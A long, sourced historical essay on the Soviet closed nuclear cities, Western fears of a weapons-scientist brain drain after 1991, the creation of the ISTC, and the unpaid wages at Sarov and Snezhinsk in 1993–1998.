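# The Collapse of the Soviet Closed Nuclear Cities and the Programmes Against Weapons-Scientist Brain Drain

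## The Soviet closed nuclear cities and what kept their scientists there, 1946–1991

In the 1990s the Russian state stopped reliably paying the ten secret cities that had designed and built the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. Western governments feared that the scientists there would sell their skills abroad, and for about two decades they paid to keep them at home and in civilian work. In 2001 the residents still lived behind tall fences, and Widener (2001), in *Nuclear Cities Face Uncertainty*, found them relying on backyard gardens for food.

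A closed city was a fenced town around a secret facility, open only to people with a permit. Russians use the abbreviation ZATO, for "closed administrative-territorial formation". The Soviet Union had dozens, some of them for missiles or spacecraft. Ten belonged to the ministry that made nuclear weapons. Until 1989 it had the deliberately dull name Ministry of Medium Machine Building, and in 1992 it became Minatom, Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy.

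In the 1990s, "brain drain" meant the loss of skilled people, either to jobs in other countries (external) or to other work at home (internal), as when a bomb designer left the institute for a local bank. A "proliferator" was a state or group trying to obtain weapons of mass destruction, though officials often used the term "rogue state". *Proliferation and the Former Soviet Union* (1994), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, suggested that nuclear and missile specialists were probably the most dangerous to lose. Most of a warhead designer's skills had no obvious civilian use, unlike those of chemists and biologists from the weapons programmes.

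### The ten cities

The first closed nuclear city grew up around a former monastery at Sarov, about 400 kilometres from Moscow. The physicists Igor Kurchatov and Yuli Khariton picked the site with General Pavel Zernov, and in April 1946 the government founded a design bureau there, KB-11, which built the first Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs. It is now VNIIEF, the older of Russia's two weapons design institutes. In 1955 the government set up the second, VNIITF, in the Urals, and about a third of the Sarov scientists moved there to start it. The remaining cities made plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the explosive materials in nuclear weapons, or assembled warheads. Gulag prisoners did much of the building. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017), a secret police general ordered the plutonium city of Ozersk built where two footpaths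 crossed in the woods.

*Stewards and Custodians* (Bukharin, 1999) lists the ten cities by the weapons work they did. The population figures below come from a classified Soviet document that the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun printed in November 1991. Cochran and Norris, analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reproduced the list and judged it authentic based on what they already knew about the cities.

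| Soviet name | Present name | Nuclear weapons work | Residents, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arzamas-16 | Sarov | Warhead design; serial production of warheads | 80,300 |
| Chelyabinsk-70 | Snezhinsk | Warhead design | 46,300 |
| Sverdlovsk-45 | Lesnoy | Serial production of warheads | 54,700 |
| Penza-19 | Zarechny | Serial production of warheads | 61,400 |
| Zlatoust-36 | Trekhgorny | Serial production of warheads | 29,800 |
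| Chelyabinsk-65 | Ozersk | Plutonium; warhead components | 83,500 |
| Tomsk-7 | Seversk | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium; warhead components | 107,700 |
| Krasnoyarsk-26 | Zheleznogorsk | Plutonium | 90,300 |
| Krasnoyarsk-45 | Zelenogorsk | Highly enriched uranium | 63,300 |
| Sverdlovsk-44 | Novouralsk | Highly enriched uranium | 88,500 |

### How closure worked

The cities' old names were cover names for postal use, each made up of the name of a larger city 50 to 100 kilometres away and a number. Sarov was briefly called Arzamas-60, but the name was dropped because the number might reveal that the city lay 60 kilometres from Arzamas. No public map showed the cities until 1992, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), a study by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO.

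A special regiment of the Interior Ministry guarded each site. Nobody could visit or move in without a pass, and according to Tikhonov (2001) in *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex*, residents also needed official permission to go out. Some lived their whole lives inside. At Arzamas-16, which the authorities cut off completely in 1948, officials erased the residents from the census. Scientists there wrote their reports by hand because the authorities did not trust typists, and they replaced sensitive terms with code words, such as "zero point" for neutron. When Andrei Sakharov, later the most famous of the hydrogen bomb's designers, visited in 1949, his colleague Yakov Zeldovich advised him that the less he knew about what did not concern him, the better off he would be.

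Exit controls at the Soviet border, as well as the fences around their cities, kept the scientists in. In May 1991 the Soviet parliament passed a fairly liberal law on leaving the country, which Russia adopted from January 1993, but the Russian rules made an exception for people who knew state secrets. According to *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (De Andreis and Calogero, 1995), the state could refuse them exit for up to five years after their last contact with secret information, even if they had resigned, and a government committee could then extend the ban case by case.

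### What the residents got for it

In exchange, the state gave them a better life than nearly anyone around them had. Tikhonov lists higher pay, generally free housing, and a much better choice of food and consumer goods at reasonable prices. The cities were comfortable places in poor, underdeveloped regions where living standards were falling in the last Soviet years. *Russian Nuclear Sites Safety Refuted*, published in The Moscow Times after these privileges had ended, reported that people used to call the residents "chocolate eaters". The physicist Lev Altshuler, who worked at Arzamas-16, remembered very large salaries for leading researchers and families that wanted for nothing. They were also sheltered from military service.

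Altshuler belonged to the elite, and not everyone lived comfortably at first. In its early years, Ozersk lacked basic infrastructure and had a serious drinking problem, while its plutonium plant poured nuclear waste into the Techa River. Conditions improved only after Stalin's death in 1953, when architects arrived to design new apartments, shops and cinemas, and nuclear workers got a five-day week and their own resorts. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, citing the historian Kate Brown's work, reports that residents at one point owned two to twenty times as many cars and appliances as the average Soviet citizen.

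Work in the closed cities also carried prestige. Each year the weapons facilities sent the Ministry of Education a list of the specialists they wanted, and the ministry filled it with the best graduates of the leading technical universities in Moscow, Leningrad and the regions. Colleges inside the cities trained engineers, but the scientists mostly came from outside. Bukharin, who describes the system, notes that the state "distributed" these graduates and obliged them to stay for at least several years, so they did not come only for the money and prestige. Still, many seem to have felt the prestige. One Ozersk resident spoke of pride that the state trusted them enough to let them live there.

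It is hard to say which of these things kept people there, since almost nobody in the Soviet period was free to choose. The nearest thing to a test is a pair of polls in Ozersk, where the government asked residents in 1989, and again in 1999 when most of the old privileges had gone, whether to open the city. Both times they voted to keep it closed. Half the nuclear scientists said they would leave if it opened. These people evidently saw the closure itself as one of the benefits. A man who grew up in Ozersk remembered his shock at seeing a beggar for the first time, at the age of six, on a family trip to another city.

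The inflow of young people, on the other hand, was thinning before the Soviet Union ended. Figures that Bukharin cites show researchers under 30 falling from 10.4 per cent of the total at VNIIEF in 1985 to 5.2 per cent in 1990. At VNIITF the share over 50 rose from 29.3 to 46.5 per cent in the same five years. (Some Russian experts told a different story about VNIITF and put the average age there at 45, so the second pair of numbers is less secure.)

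### One payer

Everything on this list came from the central government, and De Andreis and Calogero describe the population as totally dependent on its subsidies. The ministry ran the whole chain from uranium ore to finished warhead. It also ran the civilian projects that might have offered a way out of weapons work, from power reactors and lasers to dairy equipment. The institute at Arzamas-16 had about 25,000 employees in a town of 80,300 people, including children and pensioners. Most of the other jobs were in schools, shops and services that existed because of the institute.

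The scientists had little to support them if state funding stopped. The cities were remote, and outside firms could not easily get in. GAO later pointed out that the weapons scientists also had no experience of working for commercial businesses. Soviet families could not sell their free state flats to pay for a move. This hardly mattered while the money arrived, and the cities were unusually stable. But the pay, the flats and the full shops all depended on one budget line in Moscow, and the scientists lost all three when it failed in the 1990s.

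Los Alamos was the American laboratory town that Arzamas-16 most resembled, and residents of the Soviet city joked that they lived in "Los Arzamas". Los Alamos had also been a fenced town with passes at the gate, but the Atomic Energy Commission opened it to the public in 1957 and sold the houses to the people living in them in the 1960s, while the laboratory stayed behind its own fence. Los Alamos remained a company town, and a long closure of the laboratory would have hurt it badly. But a physicist who lost a job there could sell the house, apply to universities and firms across the country, and move without anyone's permission.

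### How many people

Counts of the cities' residents differ somewhat. The 1991 list adds up to 705,800. Minatom's later estimate, which GAO published in 2001, was about 760,000, including workers' families, teachers and support staff. Sokova's *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities* gives 600,000, a figure from a 1998 Russian newspaper that is hard to reconcile with the other two.

GAO's study puts employment at the nuclear enterprises themselves at about 122,000, and Bukharin's puts it at about 130,000. Both figures come from Minatom, the second from a deputy minister's remarks in January 1999. Two years of shrinkage or a slightly different list of enterprises could explain the gap. Of the 130,000, about 75,000 did defence work. The others ran support services, managed nuclear materials, cleaned up contamination or worked on commercial projects. Both totals date from well after the Soviet collapse,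 and the workforce was probably larger in 1991. VNIIEF alone shrank from about 25,000 employees in the early 1990s to between 18,000 and 20,000 in 1998.

Very few of these people could design a bomb. Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, told the US Senate in January 1992 that one or two thousand former Soviet citizens had the skill. Cochran and Norris report a CIA estimate that some 900,000 people held clearances to work with nuclear weapons in some way. About 2,000 of them had detailed knowledge of weapon design, and another 3,000 to 5,000 had worked in uranium enrichment or plutonium production. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup*, which cites Gates's testimony, describes nearly a million people as "involved in the production of nuclear weapons", but this is misleading because those with clearances included military personnel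 as well as anyone who made warheads.

*The future of Soviet researchers*, a short notice in the Basque science magazine Elhuyar, cites a Russian nuclear chief as saying that almost 3,000 specialists knew how to make a bomb and more than 15,000 knew how to produce plutonium or enrich uranium. The magazine garbled his name and post, but he is almost certainly Viktor Mikhailov, who became Minatom's first minister in March 1992. The notice is a weak source, but its figure for bomb-makers is close to the CIA's, while its figure for plutonium and enrichment is at least three times as high.

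De Andreis and Calogero quote Robert Gallucci, a senior US State Department official, explaining in 1992 why such estimates vary. He said that probably no more than 100 to 200 people had the full range of knowledge needed to direct a weapons programme from design to deployment. Thousands knew one part of the weapon thoroughly, such as the high explosives, the electronics or the shaping of the nuclear material. Adding everyone in plutonium and uranium production raised the total to tens of thousands, and including support staff brought it close to 100,000.

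A government that mainly feared a chief designer being hired abroad therefore had perhaps 200 people to think about, and could have paid them all a good salary for life. But a state starting from nothing usually finds it harder to produce plutonium or enriched uranium than to design a simple bomb. It might most want an enrichment engineer, and there were thousands of them who were not included in counts of "bomb designers". Moscow, meanwhile, faced the much more expensive problem of unemployment among 75,000 defence workers in towns with no other employer. When Western officials and Minatom spoke of "weapons scientists", they could mean groups that differed in size by a factor of several hundred.

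Knowing how to design a weapon also does not mean being able to reproduce one alone. Much of the skill was tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and from colleagues and which documents do not fully convey. Bukharin describes small expert teams, formed over many years around particular technical problems, in which newcomers learned on the job. If a team broke up, both the work and the training suffered. The knowledge had also been divided on purpose, under Zeldovich's rule about not knowing too much. Weapons are also complicated to build. One American bomb, the B-61, contains about 1,800 parts from nearly 570 contractors. All this later limited what a foreign programme could gain by hiring a single scientist. The American laboratories had the same difficulty when their own staff retired. In the 1990s they began filming interviews with retired warhead designers and assembly workers,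 because the archived blueprints and computer codes were not enough.

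## The fear of an exodus and the first Western response, 1991–1993

In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup failed within three days, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had collapsed. American officials worried first about the weapons, because thousands of warheads stood in republics that might soon be separate countries. They began to worry about the people who had designed the warheads a few months later, and Congress's first law in response dealt mostly with hardware.

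### The Nunn-Lugar law

Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Richard Lugar, a Republican from Indiana, sponsored the law, which Congress passed in November 1991. Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, put the package at $500 million, all from the 1992 defence budget. Of this, $400 million was for transporting, storing, safeguarding and destroying nuclear and other weapons, and $100 million for transporting humanitarian aid.

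In the autumn of 1991, Sam Nunn and Les Aspin, who chaired the Senate and House Armed Services Committees, proposed letting the Pentagon spend $1 billion on the Soviet Union, much of it on humanitarian relief. Opponents saw this as charity at the expense of American defence when the economy was weak, and the two men withdrew the plan in mid-November. Nunn then joined Senator Richard Lugar in proposing a smaller bill focused on destroying warheads. They argued that helping to destroy weapons aimed at the United States was a form of defence, and the Senate passed the bill by 86 votes to 8.

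Congress still controlled the spending closely. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the Pentagon had to notify four committees before it committed funds to any project, and in practice each of them could block it. Congress authorised $1.2 billion over the first three years, but by March 1994 the Pentagon had committed only $117 million. Congress also refused to carry over $208 million of unused money from the first year. The delay came partly from slow negotiations with the new republics and partly from what the Office called the "glacial rate" of American approvals. Many Russian scientists and politicians concluded that the programme existed to help American industry and disarm the Russian military.

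By 1994 the programme could also fund export controls, the conversion of defence plants and efforts to keep weapons expertise from spreading. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2005) describes the effort as starting from an emergency response to "impending chaos".

### The winter alarm

In January 1992 Robert Gates told the Senate that the "so-called brain drain problem" worried the United States more than a loss of materials or weapons. Zinberg (1995) quotes his testimony in *The Missing Link*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute. According to Alessi and Lehman, scientists at the American weapons laboratories had heard about conditions at the Russian institutes and feared a mass exodus of designers, testers and fabricators.

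The press was at least as worried. On 8 January USA Today ran a story headlined "Nuke Knowledge Coveted", and in late February the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that nuclear experts were leaving for Libya and Iran. Other reports had agents from several Middle Eastern countries recruiting in Moscow. (That same February the Russian newspaper Rossiya described the nuclear brain drain as "theoretical" so far.)

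James Baker, the US Secretary of State, visited Chelyabinsk-70 on 14 February. David Hoffman, who covered the trip for The Washington Post, described it in Arms Control Wonk's *Brain Drain* (2010). Hundreds of workers pressed their faces to the windows as Baker arrived through the snow. The scientific director, Yevgeny Avrorin, told Baker that government subsidies were dwindling and gave him a long list of products the institute could make for the market. The list included artificial diamonds, fibre optics and nuclear medicine, but the institute had no investors and no way to reach any.

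Baker had good evidence of distress among the scientists at Chelyabinsk-70, who were asking for work, but little in Hoffman's account suggests that anyone there planned to leave.

### Poverty, offers and departures

The scientists' poverty is the best-documented part of the story. According to press reports cited by the Office of Technology Assessment, a mid-level scientist earned half as much as a bus driver. In June 1993, the pay scale for a scientist with a Doctor of Sciences, a degree that takes several years of research beyond a PhD, was below that of a railway conductor.

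The evidence for job offers is weaker, because it came largely from Russian officials who had reasons to exaggerate and whose accounts changed. In March 1993 Vladimir Belugin, the director at Arzamas-16, told a French magazine that the institute had received many proposals, especially from the Middle East, but had not lost a single worker. That summer, after his staff protested over unpaid wages, Belugin announced, without producing evidence, that Iraq had offered $2 billion for a warhead. Zinberg suspects that he spoke partly out of fury, or to remind Moscow how much havoc the laboratory could create. The Office of Technology Assessment thought he might have wanted to frighten the Americans into sending more aid. Iraq was under UN sanctions and weapons inspections at the time, which makes the offer even harder to believe.

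Some estimates of how many scientists left Russia were far too high. Zinberg reports a Russian science ministry estimate that about 90,000 left in 1991 alone, 45 per cent of them for Israel and 38 per cent for Germany. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) cites a Russian statistical centre that counted slightly over 2,000 emigrants a year from the entire science sector between 1990 and 1993, at all levels of education. The centre also found that about 35,000 people from all sectors emigrated in the second half of 1992, of whom only 67 had a candidate degree, roughly a PhD, and 7 had a doctorate. That rate implies about 70,000 emigrants a year in total, so 90,000 scientists can hardly have left in 1991. The ministry's figure probably covers all emigrants, since Russia's Jews and ethnic Germans were leaving for Israel and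 Germany.

The lower count also has gaps. Many scientists went abroad temporarily. At the Ioffe Institute, for example, about 100 of the 1,200 scientists were working abroad at any given time. The emigration statistics would also have missed a bomb designer who left secretly for Libya.

Most specific stories of weapons scientists working for proliferators were rumours. The Monterey Institute of International Studies in California collected them in a chronology, which Zinberg excerpts, and cautioned that they were unsubstantiated. A Japanese weekly claimed in January 1994 that about 160 Russian nuclear and missile specialists had gone to work in North Korean laboratories since the 1980s, and that some had changed their names or taken North Korean citizenship. A Greek newspaper reported that Turkey was hiring unemployed Russian scientists at $2,300 a month. Russian scientists in Pakistan were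 reportedly on the agenda when India's home minister visited Moscow. Each of these stories came from a rival of the accused country or served a rival's interests.

Such rumours could do harm even when they were false. Ruth Stanley and Peter Lock, two social scientists whom Zinberg cites, warned in 1992 that a country which believed its neighbour was hiring bomb designers might try to recruit some itself.

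### The engineers from Miass

One group of weapons scientists, missile builders from Miass in the Urals, did try to leave for a proliferator. Miass was home to the Makeyev Design Bureau, which was responsible for the Soviet Union's submarine-launched missiles and the shorter-range Scud, which North Korea was already copying and selling.

*Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments*, compiled by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies at Monterey, gives the fullest account. In February 1992, the month of Baker's visit, a Russian named Anatoliy Rubtsov began recruiting in Miass for North Korea while posing as a government official. The pay was $1,500 to $4,000 a month. Even two years later, a scientist in the former Soviet Union could live on $300 to $400 a month. At least 60 specialists became involved. In August ten of them travelled to North Korea to check that the offer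 was genuine.

On 15 October 1992 Russian police stopped 32 of the engineers at Moscow's Sheremetyevo-2 airport. According to Tikhonov, they were already on the plane. On 5 November the authorities stopped a second group, bringing the total to 64. They held the October group at a rest house near Moscow for two months, and by January 1993 those engineers had returned to Miass. That month Russia's deputy foreign minister, Georgy Kunadze, threatened to suspend diplomatic relations with North Korea, which then promised not to employ Russian missile and nuclear specialists.

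Other accounts give different dates. The Office of Technology Assessment puts the arrests in December 1992, which is when South Korean radio reported them. A Washington Post report reprinted by the South African news site IOL puts them in the summer of 1993, but this must be wrong, because the Russian news agency Itar-Tass had reported the engineers' return home by February. The report also says that family members were travelling with the engineers, and that intelligence officials later concluded that some Makeyev scientists had reached North Korea after all.

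The Office of Technology Assessment suspected that the affair might have been a "sting", since all the travellers had the necessary visas and the police waited until they were about to leave. Rubtsov's eight months of recruiting and the August trip make this more plausible, because it is hard to see how the security services could have missed both. But the Russian state was in such disorder in 1992 that they may have missed them. Either way, North Korea wanted the engineers, and dozens of them were ready to go.

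Other, much shakier reports described nuclear physicists on their way to North Korea, ten in one account and 36 in another. The 36 supposedly tried to fly from Khabarovsk, in Russia's Far East, but CNS notes that the airport apparently had no scheduled flights to North Korea. Almost a decade later, Tikhonov's study described Miass as the only known attempt by a large group of missile experts to emigrate, and reported no concrete evidence of anyone else emigrating.

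### Why poverty alone did not predict departures

The Miass engineers behaved just as the West had feared. They were poor, their skills were valuable, and a foreign buyer offered them several times a living wage. But they were a small group. Glenn Schweitzer, an American who became the ISTC's first executive director, estimated that there were about 60,000 core specialists in weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems. According to Arms Control Wonk, 30,000 of them worked in aerospace, so the Miass group made up about one in 500 of the aerospace specialists.

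In the early 1990s, sceptics in the West pointed out that nobody had substantiated the defection of a single nuclear scientist to a hostile country, and that those who went abroad might come back. An anonymous American reviewer quoted by Zinberg went further and called the alarm "self-serving misinformation" from people who wanted subsidies for Soviet science. That charge is plausible for Belugin's claim about a $2 billion warhead, but less so for Gates, who had no laboratory to fund.

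In a 2005 briefing for RAND, an American research institute, Parachini, Mosher and colleagues argued that a simple model of supply and demand overlooks the barriers and disincentives that had kept actual cases rare. Such barriers existed in Russia in 1992. The law let the state refuse exit for years to anyone who knew secrets, and the Miass engineers got no further than the airport. A job in Pyongyang or Tripoli meant uprooting a family or leaving it behind. There were also few buyers, and the same countries (Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea) kept appearing in the reports.

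Loyalty also mattered, although it is harder to measure. In April 1992 the physicist Sergei Kapitza published an angry article, "Soviet Scientists: Low Pay, No Pay, Now Insults". Zinberg answers that Kapitza was thinking of the very top of the profession. Thousands of others worked in research institutes, production plants and storage sites, and even if they were just as patriotic on average, a few were likely to be open to an offer. A senior scientist at Los Alamos made the same point about the million or so scientists, engineers and technologists of the former Soviet Union.

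Some of the barriers were also easy to get round. Sergei Karaganov, who directed a Moscow institute for international relations, told Zinberg in 1994 that the state controlled nuclear experts tightly, but that people just below them could leave easily. He added that a foreign government could set up a laboratory in Switzerland instead of bringing a scientist home. Parachini and colleagues thought the threat extended beyond scientists to skilled technicians, retirees and key administrative staff, many of whom the first Western estimates had left out.

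Zinberg's main reply to the sceptics is that the total number of emigrants hardly matters. If five scientists go to work for Iran or Libya, it makes little difference whether 100 or 100,000 others have emigrated to Israel and Minnesota. This seems right, and it means that low emigration figures could never have settled the argument. It would still matter which five left, because weapons work depended on teams with years of shared practice. Five enrichment engineers from the same plant would have been far more useful to a proliferator than five strangers with impressive degrees. In 1992 Western governments had no good way of knowing who was being approached, and they chose to offer money to a great many people.

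### Two years to open the ISTC

On 17 February 1992, three days after the visit to Chelyabinsk-70, Baker and President Boris Yeltsin announced in the Kremlin that they would set up the International Science and Technology Center to pay weapons scientists for civilian research at home. Germany showed early interest, and the European Community and Japan then joined the project. The United States, the Community and Japan each put up about $25 million, and the United States pledged another $10 million for a sister centre in Kyiv.

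The four parties first had to agree on funding, how to choose projects and who would control the programme. They had a text by mid-1992, then waited for its translation into every official language of the Community. Alessi and Lehman think this delay harmed the agreement's chances, because in the autumn it became part of the power struggle between Yeltsin and the Russian parliament. The parties signed the agreement on 27 November 1992, but parliament refused to consider it. Nobody can know whether parliament would have approved the same text in July.

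Conservative members of parliament regarded the ISTC as a front for stealing Russian science, and nationalists resented foreign oversight of Russian research. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, scientists at the weapons laboratories suspected that a new Moscow bureaucracy would "milk" the funds before any money reached them. The centre eventually dealt with this by paying wages directly into the scientists' bank accounts, which gave institute directors and Moscow officials less control over the money.

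While they waited, the founders sent staff to Moscow to prepare projects, and Minatom lent them space in one of its institutes. But by July 1993 some Russian scientists were telling colleagues at Sandia, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, that the idea was dead.

The American laboratories had meanwhile begun paying for joint research from their own discretionary funds. They already knew some of the Russian weapons scientists from a 1988 experiment in which the two sides monitored each other's nuclear tests, and exchange visits began almost as soon as the Soviet Union dissolved. By the summer of 1993, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had sent about $1 million to Chelyabinsk-70 for laser research, and Los Alamos had joint projects with Arzamas-16 worth about $500,000. If all this money had gone to wages, it would have supported roughly 300 to 400 scientists for a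 year.

Yeltsin dissolved the parliament in September 1993 and revived the centre by decree at the end of December, without waiting for the newly elected parliament to act. A protocol allowing the centre to start work without ratification came into force on 2 March 1994, according to CORDIS's *Protocol on the establishment of an International Science and Technology Centre*, a European Union record. The centre's board first met that month. The agreement had been signed nine months after the announcement in the Kremlin, and the centre opened about 15 months after that. By then the Russian government had begun to miss paydays at both design institutes.

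## Unpaid wages in Sarov and Snezhinsk, 1993–1998

On 30 July 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, Minatom's minister, wrote to President Yeltsin that neither of the two weapons design institutes had paid its staff for July. VNIIEF in Sarov (formerly Arzamas-16) and VNIITF in Snezhinsk (formerly Chelyabinsk-70) had a combined debt of 9.5 billion roubles, roughly $10 million at the time. Mikhailov (1993) attributed the debt to the government's failure to carry out an order on priority pay that Yeltsin had signed in late February 1992, two weeks after James Baker's visit to Snezhinsk.

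Mikhailov thought Minatom could solve the problem itself. It was trying to sell highly enriched uranium to the US Energy Department and expected $240 million from the deal in 1993, some 25 times the institutes' debt. But he complained that the Finance Ministry was blocking the contracts. Vladimir Belugin made his claim about Iraq and the $2 billion warhead that same summer, and the letter helps explain his anger.

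### The telegram of June 1995

Two years later the pay order still had not been carried out. On 20 June 1995 S. Sulakshin, who chaired the subcommittee on the military-industrial complex in the Duma, the lower house of parliament, sent a telegram about VNIIEF to Oleg Lobov, the secretary of Russia's Security Council. According to the National Security Archive's translation, *Government Telegram*, VNIIEF had received only half of its authorised money by 18 June. (Sulakshin must have meant half of what was due by then, since half of the whole year's money would have been on schedule.) The institute had no money for May's salaries or for advance payments for June.

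The 1992 order had set the specialists' pay at 14.6 times the minimum wage. In 1993 Mikhailov had asked for only enough to pay 10 times the minimum, and the institutes did not reliably get even that. Sulakshin listed two later presidential decrees and a government resolution that officials had also ignored. Staff in Sarov were holding spontaneous rallies and demanding punishment for whoever was responsible. Sulakshin accused the Finance Ministry of "sabotage" and warned that the safety of the Russian arsenal was at risk.

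Both men were asking for money, and a warning about the arsenal was a good way to get it, but other reports support the basic facts. On 8 June the newspaper Rossiiskaya Gazeta had reported a strike over unpaid wages in Sarov, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *More Problems with Russian Nuclear Security*, a digest of the Russian press. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, presented the two documents in *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016) as evidence that conditions were worse than American analysts had known. The unpaid wages were already public knowledge. In August 1994 The Moscow Times reported that workers in the closed cities of Siberia and the Urals had gone four months without pay, and a diplomat put a top scientist's salary at about $143 a month. The documents mainly add the names of the people arguing over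 the money and show how little difference the president's own orders made.

### Between the budget and the payday

The wage arrears began with cuts to the defence order, the state's yearly purchase of weapons work. The country stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1988 and plutonium for weapons in 1994. By 1998, according to Bukharin, it was making less than a tenth as many new and replacement warheads as before. Most of these cuts made sense with the Cold War over, but in some cases the budget was so short of money that the order fell below what the arsenal technically needed.

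The Finance Ministry paid out about half of the money budgeted for the remaining work. By 1 December 1996, Minatom had received 50 per cent of that year's allocation, according to *Russian budget-cutters court environmental disaster*, an article in the Australian activist weekly Green Left. Mikhailov said much the same about 1997. Kudrik (1998), writing for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, puts the 1997 figure at 30 per cent, but for military contracts alone. Minatom as a whole could absorb the shortfall because it earned most of its income from power stations and exports, but the design institutes had much less to sell.

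The Finance Ministry was probably withholding money out of expediency rather than as sabotage. The government had only just brought hyperinflation under control and was failing to collect its taxes, and withholding money already promised in the budget was easier than persuading parliament to promise less. Unpaid wages built up across the whole country. *The Wage Arrears Crisis in Russia* cites official estimates that they grew from 22.1 trillion roubles at the end of March 1996 to 38.7 trillion at the end of the year. The average worker who was owed wages was waiting for about two and three-quarter months' pay.

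On 22 January 1996 Yeltsin decreed an end to pay delays, but *Federal Shutdown, Russian Style*, in The Christian Science Monitor, pointed out that the 1996 budget contained no money for his promises on back pay. In 1997 he set another deadline, and his first deputy prime minister, Anatoly Chubais, said on television that the government could not meet it. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reported that Yeltsin then gave soldiers priority, with payment due in two months, and told most other public employees to expect their money by 1 January 1998.

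The little money available tended to go to workers who could cause disruption. In December 1996, with a strike halting more than half of Russia's coal mines, Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin sent the miners $136 million, according to RFE/RL (1996). He admitted that large sums promised earlier had often never arrived. Times Higher Education's *Secret cities get dollars* (1998) describes a general pattern in which a hunger strike or similarly drastic protest won one group brief relief, but arrears built up again within months. Weapons scientists had little leverage because the law barred them from striking and a halt in warhead design did not disrupt public services.

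Bunn, Bukharin and colleagues explain in *Retooling Russia's Nuclear Cities* that the institutes' directors feared a social explosion if they laid people off. They tried to stretch the money over the entire staff instead, so nearly everyone got too little, too late. This also kept registered unemployment in the ten cities at about 3.5 per cent in 1997, although thousands of people with jobs had no pay and little to do. To pay wages at all, the institutes borrowed from Russian banks at high interest. They had no means of repaying the loans, so part of any later budget money was already owed to the banks.

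The closed cities that produced uranium and plutonium were better off. They earned income from foreign contracts, including the uranium sale that Mikhailov had wanted, which eventually went through. Conditions at the warhead plants were probably as desperate as at the design institutes, but there is less evidence because the security services let almost no foreigners near the plants.

### The towns

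When an institute went unpaid, its town had little money. Bukharin mentions housing shortages and worsening health care, and the local governments paid small, irregular pensions. Sarov is the clearest example of a town whose finances did not collapse along with its institute's.

A 1992 law let the closed cities keep nearly all the taxes they collected. They used it to offer tax breaks to companies that registered there, even if they did business elsewhere. More than a hundred companies registered in Sarov, and each paid part of its tax saving into funds for new businesses, the police and municipal works. By 1998 Bunn and colleagues found the city government in far better financial shape than VNIIEF, the city's main employer, which owed thousands of residents their wages. The managers of the business fund told Bunn's group that none of its money went to the institute.

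The Finance Ministry also wanted this revenue. Kudrik (1998) reported in March that amendments taking the local taxes away from the cities had just passed hearings in the Duma. Sarov's administration expected more unrest, which it thought would endanger nuclear safety.

### The death of Vladimir Nechai

By late October 1996, staff at VNIITF in Snezhinsk had gone about five months without pay. On 30 October the institute's director, Vladimir Nechai, took his own life in his office. He was a theoretical physicist who had led VNIITF for eight years and had spent almost forty years in the nuclear programme.

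Nechai had told Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, that he was paying his workers with bank loans. Boris Murashkin, a physicist at VNIITF, told Physics Today that the pain of facing the workers was "possibly the main reason" for Nechai's death (*Suicide and Resignation at Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs Symbolizes Plight of Scientists*). Nechai's deputy, Vladislav Nikitin, said that the institute had written to Yeltsin, parliament and Chernomyrdin and had received no reply (quoted in Reeves 1996, *Bills drive top Russian scientist to suicide*). Accounts of Nechai's note differ. Physics Today describes a request to his wife that he be buried in the town, while Bunn and colleagues cite a report that he wrote of his shame before his unpaid staff. Physics Today cautioned that his personal reasons may never be known.

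Belugin had resigned as director of VNIIEF a few weeks earlier. Scientists there attributed his resignation to ill health, although he had also admitted being frustrated with Minatom. Both design institutes had lost their directors within about two months.

The next day, nuclear scientists called on the government to fund their institutes, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Scientists Appeal to Russian Government* (1996). On 11 December, more than 100 representatives of the warhead factories picketed the government's headquarters in Moscow, and a union official said the workers were owed 1.3 trillion roubles, or about $235 million. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Weapons Workers Protest* (1996) covers the picket but mentions no government concession. None of these accounts mentions a special payment to Snezhinsk.

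Some back pay must have reached the town in the following months, because by September 1997 the arrears stood at a little over three months rather than sixteen. They were still bad enough that VNIITF's managers joined union leaders in warning of a strike. The managers and union leaders told Itar-Tass that the state owed the institute 111 billion roubles (about $19 million) for that year, mostly for wages, Nilsen (1997) reported for Bellona. Chernomyrdin had sent the miners seven times that amount in a single transfer. Mikhailov later called 1997 the worst year ever for financing the nuclear complex.

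### Protests and the rouble crash

Staff in Sarov were also owed three months' wages, and on 16 September 1997 they protested after working hours because they had no formal right to strike. Kudrik (1997) puts the state's wage debt to the city at about half a million dollars. That figure can't be right, because the institute had at least 18,000 employees and each would have been owed less than $10 a month.

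In July 1997 some 100 nuclear power workers rallied in Moscow after a 400-kilometre march from Smolensk. Yeltsin summoned Mikhailov to his holiday residence and told him to pay the workers as soon as possible, according to RFE/RL (1997). Weapons workers got no such quick response, and by the spring of 1998 many at the main weapons institutes had gone more than seven months without pay and had used up their Soviet-era savings. On 23 July thousands of VNIIEF employees went on strike.

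The government had just promised to clear its debts to defence enterprises within about six weeks. Before that deadline, it devalued the rouble and defaulted on part of its debt, and Yeltsin sacked the cabinet. Nature's *Pay crisis deepens as Russian ruble plummets* (1998) reported that the promises to repay scientists had collapsed. The rouble lost more than half its value within a month, and so did the back pay, which the state owed in roubles.

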